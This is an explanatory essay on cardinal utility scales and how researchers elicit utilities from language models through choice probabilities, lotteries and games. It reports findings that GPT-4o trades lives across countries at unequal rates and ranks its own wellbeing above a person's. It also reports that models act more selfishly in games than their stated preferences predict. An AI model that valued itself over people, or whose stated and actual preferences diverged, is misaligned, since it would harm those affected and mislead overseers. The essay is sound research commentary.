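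Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* derives a utility scale from choice probabilities without assuming a particular curve relating them to utility differences. Davidson and Marschak (1958) restate his conditions in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. They call u a utility function if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), where P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b. The second inequality rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d) must also hold. Debreu also assumes that the probabilities vary continuously and that there are enough options to fill any gap. Under these conditions, a utility function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

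This gives an interval scale without using lotteries, but the scale has no unit until we stipulate which choice probability counts as a gap of 1, for example 73% on the logit scale or 84% on Thurstone's. The stipulation is harmless for a single agent, but it matters when we compare two agents whose noise has different shapes. Suppose one agent follows Bradley and Terry's formula and the other Thurstone's, and we match their units at 73%. A gap at which each agent chooses the better option 98.2% of the time is then 4 units for the first agent and 3.4 for the second. If we matched the units at 98.2% instead, the gaps at 73% would be unequal.

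### Choices that never vary

Davidson and Marschak saw a more serious problem. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so by the definition above the two differences in utility are equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They quote an old adage from psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never", and they consider excluding such pairs from the definition. That would have required new axioms, which they had not worked out. In the extreme case, an agent that never wavers would have no unit, and *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a utility function derived from noise is then "immaterial".

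The underlying problem remains even if certainties are excluded. People reliably choose 6 cents over 5 because the comparison is easy, and a comparison can be easy even when little is at stake. Someone may waver for weeks between two jobs but never hesitate between two prices for the same tin of soup. On a scale built from noise, the gap between the prices is larger than the gap between the jobs. One could restrict the method to options of one kind, such as jobs, that are about equally hard to compare. This would make ratios of differences meaningful within that group, but the agent would then have one unit for jobs and another for soup, with no way to convert between them.

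### Language models as noisy choosers

Language models seem to offer a better case, because their noise comes from a known formula. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax sampling then picks one using the Boltzmann formula, with the scores in place of the advantages and 1/τ in place of β, where τ is called the temperature. The scores are called logits because at τ = 1 the difference between two scores is the log-odds of the two tokens.

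*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this procedure is exactly a random utility model. If we add τ times an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each score and pick the token with the highest total, the probability of picking each token is its softmax probability. Economists have long used the same model for people, but they have to assume the distribution of the noise and infer the scores from choices. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the scores directly. They can measure the gap between two scores even when the choice is practically certain, which Davidson and Marschak could not do.

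The scores are still not utilities. Buchanan and Foster connect the two by assuming that

score of option i in prompt x = κ·Vᵢ(x) + ζ(x),

where V is utility, κ is a positive constant that converts utility into logits, and ζ(x) is the same for every token and so cancels. The log-odds of i over j are then (κ/τ)·(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), and κ/τ does the job of β. The researcher knows τ, which Buchanan and Foster keep at 1, but not κ, so the ambiguity between β and the scale of utility reappears in κ. They deal with it by choosing a unit for V and assuming that κ is the same in every prompt.

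Their experiment covered twelve models, seven of them open-weight and five proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between two investment portfolios after reading the expected return and standard deviation of both, and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster modelled utility as

V = μ − λR, with R = μ² + σ²,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and λ measures aversion to risk. (They write λ as β.) With R held fixed, one more percentage point of return adds exactly 1 to V, so κ is the number of logits per point. Many models favour whichever option comes first, or second. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair in both orders and combined the results so that the effect of position cancelled.

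All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. All were risk-averse, with λ between about 0.003 and 0.011. The constant κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B).

In the paper's example prompt, portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The estimates imply that B's utility exceeds A's by 5.1 points of return for Gemma and 3.2 points for Llama. In logits, the gaps are 7.6 and 0.12, so Gemma should choose B 99.95% of the time and Llama 53% of the time. Gemma's preference is therefore 1.6 times as strong as Llama's when measured in points, but about 60 times as strong when measured in logits. Nearly all of the difference between the models' logit gaps comes from κ, and nothing in the experiment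 indicates that Gemma cares more about money.

The points are not a natural unit either, because Buchanan and Foster chose return as the measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops a general theory of such units. It treats people's utilities as comparable when a utility difference of t represents, for each person, the value of t additional units of the same commodity. This requires only ordinal preferences, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the resulting numbers reflect how much anyone enjoys anything.

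In robustness checks, Buchanan and Foster also found that κ varies within a single model. They reworded the prompt in two ways, drew portfolio pairs at random instead of selecting them for statistical efficiency, and let four of the models reason in writing before answering.

| Estimated κ | Original prompt | Compact wording | Neutral wording | Random pairs | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
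| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.330 | 0.335 | 0.260 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.186 | 0.457 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 1.161 | 1.467 | 2.027 | not tested |

For Llama, one logit corresponds to about 26 points of return with the original prompt, 49 with the compact wording and 5.5 after written reasoning. A unit that changes ninefold with the format of the question is of little use for comparing preferences across contexts. The compact wording also cut Llama's λ from 0.009 to 0.0002, so the instability is not confined to κ.

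Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also shifted the log-odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster score this on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means no shift. Gemma 4 scored lowest, at 0.12, and Llama 3.1 (8B) scored highest, at 0.92. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of options is fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences is not. The ranking of the models is less secure, because the index measures shifts in logits, which tend to be larger for a model with a large κ. If the average scores were typical of each pair of portfolios, they would correspond to shifts of about 2.7 logits for Gemma and 0.16 for Llama. Dividing by κ gives 1.8 points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama, so Llama is the less stable of the two in that unit.

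The clearest evidence that κ measures precision comes from a training experiment. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same, almost neutral attitude to risk, but with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and obtained values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. An engineer can thus quadruple all of a model's utilities, as measured in logits, while aiming for the same trade-off between risk and return. Sharper choices alone don't show that the third copy cares four times as much as the first, and the experiment provides no other evidence that it does.

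### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested putting Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism into practice by counting the smallest increments of pleasure that a person can perceive. Psychologists call such an increment a just-noticeable difference, or jnd. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) turned the suggestion into a theorem in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*.

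Argenziano and Gilboa start from a familiar failure of standard theory, whose axioms require indifference to be transitive. A tea drinker may be unable to tell 10 grams of sugar from 11, or 11 from 12, and still prefer 12 to 10. Economists describe such a chooser with a semi-order, in which the agent prefers a to b exactly when u(a) − u(b) is greater than some threshold δ. We can set δ to 1 and count how many noticeable steps separate two options. Small changes to u between the steps don't affect the agent's choices, so the scale is not perfectly fixed, but Argenziano and Gilboa call it "almost unique". If two outcomes are a hundred steps apart, an uncertainty of about one step hardly matters.

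To compare people, Edgeworth treated one person's jnd as equal to another's. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a weak condition on society's preferences leads to the same policy: society must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of that person's jnd. Suppose Ann and Bob both rate their worst outcome 0 and their best 10. Ann notices differences greater than 1 and Bob notices differences greater than 0.5. Their weights are 1 and 2, so moving Bob from worst to best adds 20 to the sum and doing the same for Ann adds 10. (The abstract of Argenziano and Gilboa (2017), in *Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, describes the weights as proportional to the jnds, but only the inverse counts every jnd equally.)

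This method is attractive because it needs only choices. In the later version, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue that limited discernment is also more realistic than the perfect discernment standard theory assumes. But under the theorem, Bob counts twice as much as Ann because he can tell twice as many outcomes apart. If he merely has a better palate, it is hard to see why his dinner should matter more. Greaves's doubt about counting distinguishable levels of happiness applies here too.

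It isn't clear what would count as a just-noticeable difference (jnd) for an AI system. One candidate is the gap at which the system picks the better option 75% of the time, a common threshold in psychophysics. That gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 logits, so it is the choice-noise unit with a different reference probability. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, this jnd would be about 0.7 points of return for Gemma 4 and 28 points for Llama 3.1 (8B).

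Another candidate is the smallest difference the hardware can represent. At temperature 0 a model always picks the token with the highest score, so any difference that survives rounding determines its choice. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In the standard 32-bit format it is about 1.0000001. If a planner stores its utilities between 1 and 2, switching it from bfloat16 to the 32-bit format multiplies the number of steps in that range by 65,536. Its choices would change only where two options had been tied or nearly tied, but its weight in Argenziano and Gilboa's sum would grow by the same factor. The number of steps also depends on where the arbitrary zero is set, because the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Adding 1,000 to every utility would leave the 16-bit planner unable to distinguish most of the options it could before.

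A third possible threshold is the smallest change in the input that alters the output. A language model reads numerals as text, so it may distinguish returns of 5.01% and 5.02% as easily as returns of 5% and 9%. Human perceptual thresholds change little from day to day, but engineers can alter each of these thresholds in an AI system by changing a sampling setting, a number format or the wording of a prompt. Under the just-noticeable-difference proposal, every such change would count as a change in how much the system's preferences matter.

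### Reward as log probability

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, start from probabilities instead of errors. They observe that we sometimes attribute purposes to a system with no explicit reward signal, because it tends to produce some histories more than others. They then ask what a reward function must look like if more probable events are to be more desirable, and impose three requirements:

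- Rewards are real numbers.
- Rewards add up. The reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that one has had coffee.
- Rewards agree with probabilities. One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

These requirements leave almost no freedom. By the third, the reward depends only on the probability, so we can write it as f(p) for some increasing function f. The probability of coffee and a croissant is the probability of coffee multiplied by the probability of a croissant given coffee. By the second requirement, f must therefore turn products into sums:

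f(p·q) = f(p) + f(q).

An event with probability 1/4 thus has twice the reward of an event with probability 1/2, and one with probability 1/8 has three times the reward. The values in between follow because f is increasing. For example, 0.1³ = 0.001 lies between (1/2)¹⁰ and (1/2)⁹, so f(0.1) must be between 3 and 3.33 times f(1/2). Higher powers narrow the range further, until only the logarithm is left:

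r = k·ln p, with k greater than 0.

Ortega and Braun state this result in their first theorem, which leaves k arbitrary. They say that k "merely determines the units" and set it to 1, which expresses rewards in nats. Setting k to 1/ln 2 would express them in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If coffee has probability 1/2 and a croissant after coffee has probability 1/4, the rewards are −1 and −2 bits, and the reward for both is −3 bits. The rewards form a ratio scale because the zero is fixed: an event that is certain always has a reward of 0, and all other rewards are negative. John Wentworth has used the same logarithm to relate utility maximisation to description length.

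The constant k only sets the unit, like the choice between metres and feet. But the scale becomes a free choice again when someone already has a list of desirabilities and wants to convert them into rewards. Ortega and Braun's second theorem shows that for desirabilities d and any positive number α, there are probabilities under which the reward is α·d plus a constant. If two outcomes have desirabilities of 1 and 0, α = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and α = 2 gives 0.88 and 0.12. Ortega and Braun call 1/α a temperature, and α has the same role as β. Nats measure the strength of a tendency exactly, but converting desirabilities to nats still requires a free choice of α.

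The third requirement is also hard to accept. A robot learning to walk might fall in nine attempts out of ten. Falling would then have a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 and walking a reward of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3, making falling more desirable. Ortega and Braun can reply that reward depends on the robot's own probabilities, not the observed frequencies. They give the agent and its environment separate probabilities, so the robot may still expect to walk. But this reply fails once the robot learns. In one of their examples, an agent watches a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and gradually adjusts its predictions. As the predictions improve, its average reward for what it observes rises towards −0.33 nats per toss, whether or not it has any reason to want heads. A robot that learned to predict its own falls would likewise come to "prefer" them.

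The size of the reward is likewise a poor guide to how well things are going for the agent. Ortega and Braun define the utility of a sequence as its average reward per step and show that the expected utility is the negative of the entropy rate, a measure of unpredictability. A perfectly predictable process, such as a stopped clock, would therefore have the highest possible utility. An agent that chooses evenly among eight equally good meals would have an expected reward of −2.1 nats per meal, compared with −0.7 for an agent that chooses evenly between two.

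### Paying for information

We can avoid identifying desirability with probability by giving the agent a utility function and a separate cost for departing from its habits. The cost uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence of p from q is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if q gives two options probabilities of 0.5 each and p gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.88 × ln 1.76 + 0.12 × ln 0.24, or about 0.33 nats.

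Let q be the agent's default, the probabilities with which it would act if it paid no attention to utility. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ pᵢuᵢ − D(p‖q)/β.

To find the best p, define p* by p*ᵢ = qᵢ·exp(βuᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of qⱼ·exp(βuⱼ) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives uᵢ = (ln(p*ᵢ/qᵢ) + ln Z)/β. When we substitute this into the agent's objective, the terms in q cancel and leave

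(ln Z − D(p‖p*))/β.

Z does not depend on p, so the agent does best by making the divergence from p* equal to 0, which means choosing p = p*. For any two options, the log-odds are then

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) + β(uᵢ − uⱼ).

If the default treats all options equally, this is the Boltzmann formula again, but β now has an interpretation. The agent gives up 1/β units of utility for every nat by which it departs from its default, so 1/β is an exchange rate between utility and information. For example, with two options whose utilities are 1 and 0, a default of 0.5 each and β = 2, the agent chooses the better option with probability 0.88. This raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.88, but the departure of 0.33 nats carries a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72. Any further departure would increase the penalty by more than it increased expected utility.

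If processing information actually uses up something the agent needs, such as time or energy, the utility it loses per nat is a fact about the agent, and 1/β qualifies as a natural unit. If the penalty exists only because an engineer wrote it into the objective, 1/β is a number the engineer chose. Even in the first case, 1/β describes how precisely the agent chooses. Suppose someone moves a delivery planner to a faster computer, which halves the utility it loses per nat. Its β doubles and its choices become sharper. Differences in its utilities also double when expressed in multiples of 1/β, although the planner values a punctual delivery over a late one exactly as it did before. Using 1/β as a shared unit for two agents assumes that a nat is an equal loss to both, which the mathematics of KL divergence does not support.

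The default creates a further difficulty because an observer sees p but not q. Suppose an agent chooses the first of two options 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 2. If its default is 50%, the first option is better by 2/β. If its default is 88%, the options are equally good. If its default is 95%, the first option is worse by about 0.9/β, and the agent chooses it less often than it would by default. So an observer who is mistaken about the default can get even the sign of the difference wrong.

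The position bias in Buchanan and Foster's experiment works like such a default. Qwen 3 (14B) favoured the first option by an average of 1.4 logits regardless of its content, the same effect as 2.2 extra points of return. They could remove the bias by swapping the two portfolios, because nobody thinks that a portfolio becomes more valuable by appearing first. A habit that depends on the content is harder to deal with. If a model tends to pick the fund with the more familiar name, that tendency could belong to its default or its utility function, and swapping the positions will not show which.

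## How are cardinal utilities elicited from language models, and do they hold up?

The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's experiment had numerical returns, so a percentage point of return could serve as a unit. Most of the outcomes that people worry an AI system might prefer, such as its own survival, have no such number. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) nevertheless fitted utility scales covering hundreds of unrelated outcomes to 23 language models. They used such scales to derive "exchange rates", such as the number of lives in one country that a model would give up for one life in another. Several 2026 papers test whether these kinds of utilities are consistent and whether they predict anything a model does.

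### From forced choices to a scale

The procedure has four steps.

1. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the model ("You receive a kayak") and others the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%").
2. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They put each question in both orders and pooled the answers, which gave a probability of choosing each outcome. A model that always answers "A" therefore scores 50% for both.
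3. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They started from a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then mostly asked about pairs that had close utilities and few comparisons so far.
4. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own standard deviation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

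If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x 92% of the time. If σ(x) is 2 instead, this falls to 69%.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. The largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

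Complete and transitive preferences only give an order, which any increasing transformation of the utility function preserves. In the paper's introduction to the theory, however, their utility function is described as unique up to positive affine transformation. The cardinal information needed for meaningful units has to come from another assumption, which differs between the paper's results.

| Result | What it needs | Assumption behind it |
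|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes; frequency of cycles | An order | Completeness and transitivity |
| How often a free-form answer names the top-ranked option | An order | The ranking also applies to open questions |
| Ratios of gaps between average utilities | An interval scale | Independent, normally distributed noise |
| Match between a lottery's utility and its expected utility | An interval scale | The noise scale agrees with the lottery scale |
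| Size of the mismatch, compared across models | An interval scale and a shared unit | The rule that sets each model's unit |
| Similarity of two models' utilities, measured by the cosine | An interval scale and a zero for each model | The rule that centres each scale |
| Exchange rate within the tested quantities | An order | The model is indifferent at that rate |
| Exchange rate beyond the tested quantities | An interval scale | The fitted curve continues unchanged |

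The cosine measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and it depends heavily on where the zero of each utility scale is set. Suppose one model gives two outcomes utilities of 0 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 0. The cosine is 0. If we add 10 to every utility, it rises to 0.995, although the models still disagree completely. If we centre each list on its own average, it becomes −1. Of the three, only the centred value, which equals the ordinary correlation, reflects that disagreement.

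### A unit that moves with the option pool

Like the Boltzmann formula, the formula in the fourth step does not fix a unit, because multiplying every average and every standard deviation by 10 leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Whoever fits the model has to choose one, and a common convention in statistics is to rescale the averages so that their standard deviation across the pool is 1. Mazeika and colleagues report utilities roughly between −3 and 3, about the range that 500 normally distributed values would cover on such a scale, although other conventions could produce the same range.

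A unit based on the spread of utilities depends on which outcomes the researcher included. Three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of √(2/3), or 0.82, so the gap between the first two is 1/0.82 = 1.22 standard deviations. Adding an option with a utility of 10 raises the standard deviation to 3.96 and shrinks the same gap to 0.25 standard deviations, even though the agent's attitude to the first two options has not changed. The ratio of the gap between the first two options to the gap between the second and third is still 1, because rescaling multiplies both gaps by the same factor.

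Setting the worst option in the pool to 0 and the best to 1 has the same weakness. The gap between the first two options falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the new option is added. We can avoid this by keeping the same two outcomes as references whatever else enters the pool, as with A and C in the calibration at the start. If the options at 0 and 2 are the references, the gap is 0.5 both before and after the addition.

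*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead bases the unit on the noise in the language model's choices. It fits Thurstone's model to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, with σ fixed at 1 for every item. A gap of 1 then means that the language model chooses the higher-utility item 76% of the time, whatever else is in the pool. But this is the choice-noise unit again, so its size changes with the language model's precision.

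Similar problems arise when researchers compare one model across settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeats the *Utility Engineering* procedure on 50 outcomes in several deployment contexts and gives the outcome "no change" a utility of 0 in all of them. Centring each context on its own average would, according to the paper, confuse real changes in utility with shifts in the baseline. The anchor fixes the zero point but does not fix the unit, because the fit still estimates a noise level for each outcome.

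### What an exchange rate measures

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in a given country. They then fitted a curve for each good X,

U(N units of X) = a·ln N + b,

where a and b differ between goods. Suppose a is 0.5 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. N American lives then match one Japanese life when 0.5·ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10. This is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o. They also report that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

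If a model is indifferent between ten American lives and one Japanese life, the exchange rate of 10 is an ordinal result. It stays the same under any increasing transformation of utility, so it needs no unit of utility. It doesn't show that the model assigns a Japanese life ten times the utility of an American life. On the curve above, ten American lives have a utility only 1.15 higher than one American life, and that difference has no meaning until someone fixes the unit.

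The curve matters when the rate lies outside the quantities tested. For individuals' wellbeing, those quantities ran from about 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, but one reported rate is 6.4 × 10²¹. No comparison in that range could have shown such an indifference point directly. The logarithmic curve produces rates this large whenever the slope is small compared with the gap. With a gap of 2.5, a slope of 0.05 gives a rate of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Raising the slope to 0.1, a change that would barely be visible on a graph, cuts the rate by a factor of about 70 billion, to e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰.

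Even the moderate rates may depend on the format of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o had to favour one side on the four-point scale, and its answers produced a hierarchy of countries. When a five-point scale offered a neutral midpoint, it consistently chose that midpoint, valuing all lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same tendency across 24 language models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

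The results may partly reflect how indifferent models break ties when forced to choose, but tie-breaking can't fully explain them if the quantities differ. A model that values all lives equally and tends to name Japan in a tie would still save five Americans over one Japanese person. With a true exchange rate of 10, it would save the Japanese person instead. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated that a model might deny such preferences when asked outright, and they regard the pattern across many choices as more revealing than the denial. But the model produces both, and neither format clearly shows what it would do if lives were at stake. The exchange rate is best read as a result about forced choices until someone finds the same rate in another format.

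### Lotteries, standard gambles and price lists

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a separate utility to each lottery and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's outcomes. The average difference between the two was smaller in more capable models. They found a similar trend when they left the probabilities unstated, for example by comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

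This is their most important evidence for a cardinal scale, because choice noise and gambles are separate ways to derive an interval scale and could disagree. If the noise scale puts B halfway between A and C, and the model is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, then two independent measurements support the same ratio of utility differences.

However, the average difference is in units of utility. An error of 0.5 in the small pool above is 0.61 standard deviations with three options and 0.13 with four. Comparing the errors of two models therefore assumes a shared unit. A researcher can avoid this assumption by dividing each error by the utility gap between the lottery's best and worst outcomes.

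Economists usually elicit cardinal utilities from lotteries alone. In the standard gamble, the method that gave B a utility of 0.7, the researcher varies a probability until the respondent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure outcome. In a price list, the researcher keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount. For example, the respondent might choose between $10 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then between $20 and the same gamble, and so on. If they prefer the gamble to $40 but prefer $50 to the gamble, their certainty equivalent (the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble) is about $45. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, $45 has a utility of 0.5.

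*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies certainty equivalents and price lists to language models. The expected value of the gamble above is $50, so the respondent gives up $5 to avoid the risk. The benchmark divides this risk premium by the spread of the bet to compare bets with different stakes and units. If we measure the spread by the standard deviation, which is $50, the result is 0.1 whether the amounts are in dollars, cents or yen. The ratio lets us compare models' attitudes to risk without comparing their utilities.

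Both methods are meant to find the point at which the respondent switches, but some models do not have a clear one. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) records how often models took a gamble instead of a sure option. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% of the time when it had the lower. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 83% and 54%. A price list would locate GPT-5 nano's switching point precisely, but GPT-4o mini would switch back and forth. Even GPT-5 nano was not stable when the expected values were equal, taking the gamble on 14% of those trials in one condition and 44% in another.

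*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, March 2026) presents a method designed for inconsistent respondents. It assumes that the respondent chooses between lotteries by the Boltzmann formula, with expected utilities in place of rewards and 1/σ in place of β, where σ measures the response error. The method sets the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and the highest to 1, then looks for the utility function u and the σ that make the observed choices most probable. The data depend on u only at the payoffs in the lotteries, so the method can join those points with straight lines. The calculation first finds u/σ, which runs from 0 to 1/σ, and then uses the top value to separate u from σ.

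For example, suppose the best-fitting values of u/σ are 0 for $0, 3 for $50 and 5 for $100. Then σ is 0.2, and $50 has a utility of 3/5 = 0.6. The respondent should prefer $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100 by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 logits, which means choosing it 62% of the time. If another respondent has values of 0, 6 and 10, the utility of $50 is still 0.6, but σ is 0.1 and the probability rises to 73%. The second respondent's greater precision results in a smaller σ, not larger utilities.

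Chen and Liu acknowledge that the method can separate u from σ only because the endpoints are fixed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a model that it applies to language models, and it too sets the endpoints to 0 and 1. The resulting unit is set by convention, but it doesn't depend on the noise or the rest of the pool.

Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated decision-maker, so its performance on language models is unknown. The method also requires the utility function u to be concave, which rules out risk-seeking preferences. GPT-4o mini chose the gamble in 57% of trials where the options had equal expected values, which suggests that this assumption would not fit every model.

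### Do language models satisfy the axioms?

A utility derived from lotteries is valid only to the extent that the model's choices satisfy the axioms behind it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and counted how many of their decisions complied. Models that reasoned in writing before answering consistently complied more often than models that did not. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without this reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they estimated utilities only for reasoning models. This casts some doubt on the results of *Utility Engineering*, which required an immediate one-letter answer, although its larger models produced very few cyclic preferences.

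Tak and colleagues then estimated the utility of money for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They assumed that a gain of x dollars has utility x^ρ, so that ρ = 1 makes utility proportional to money and a lower ρ indicates risk aversion. The estimated ρ was close to 1. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value, and it weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities.

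This closely matches expected utility theory, but it may be weak evidence about the model's preferences. A model that treats "a 10% chance of $100 or a guaranteed $5" as an arithmetic problem will calculate $10, compare it with $5 and take the gamble. Its elicited utility function is then just the number of dollars. Outcomes such as a shutdown or a scientific discovery don't come with a number to use in this calculation, so a model that satisfies the axioms for money gambles may still violate them for these outcomes.

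The estimates also changed with the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the instruction described the fear as mild. Adding a "fear" direction to its internal activations had a more gradual effect. Both methods lowered ρ. The model also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. A model with this preference may give Mazeika and colleagues' lotteries with unstated probabilities a lower utility than the expected utility of their outcomes.

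### One ordering or several?

Thurstone's model treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders, with four prompt wordings and randomised labels.

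Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If the choices come from one ordering with the same kind of noise on every item, the model must choose x over z at least 80% of the time. They measured how far the choices fell short of this requirement, and in nearly all cases the shortfall was larger than sampling error could produce. When they analysed each wording and each presentation order separately, the violations remained significant for every model and task.

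Chawla and colleagues say that no random utility model can account for this shortfall, but they use that term only for models in which the noise on every item is independent and has the same distribution. Mazeika and colleagues' model in *Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have its own standard deviation, which is enough to produce the shortfall. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then chooses x over y 63% of the time and y over z 92% of the time, but x over z only 74% of the time, even though there is a single ordering throughout. The shortfall alone therefore does not refute their model.

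A cycle among majority choices would refute a model in which the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. It is less clear how common these cycles are. Mazeika and colleagues, who used different outcomes, found few in the largest of their models.

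Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings and draws one of them for each answer. Such mixtures often predicted the choices better than a single ordering. They estimated the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. For the runaway car, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. They interpret the multiple orderings as a plurality of perspectives that the models absorbed from millions of authors and many annotators. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on the populations of cities. Only one ordering of those is correct, so the model's several orderings more likely reflect different ways of guessing.

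If the mixture account is right, a fitted utility gap may not be the strength of any preference. Suppose that a model uses an ordering in which x is better than y by 3 logits half the time, and one in which y is better than x by 1 logit the other half. Overall it chooses x 61% of the time, which looks like a mild preference of 0.45 logits. This doesn't match the gap in either ordering or their average, which is 1 logit in favor of x.

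### Do elicited preferences predict behaviour?

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared what models choose in questionnaires with what they do in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen instruments, ten established and five new, including price lists and tasks in which the model divides money between itself and another person. In three games with a scripted partner, the same models contributed to a public good, tried to avert a collective loss or drew on a shared resource.

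Abels and colleagues described both sets of choices with one utility function that weights money, inequality and the environment. An altruism parameter splits the weight on money between the model's own payoff and its partner's, from 0 (all on its own) to 1 (all on its partner's). To separate the scale of utility from the precision of the choices, they required the absolute values of the three weights to sum to 1 and measured payoffs in units of ten tokens.

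In the battery, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Their weights on the environment were also much higher in the battery than in the games. Abels and colleagues then used the battery's estimates to predict choices in the final round of each game, when the models had no future rounds to consider. The models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted.

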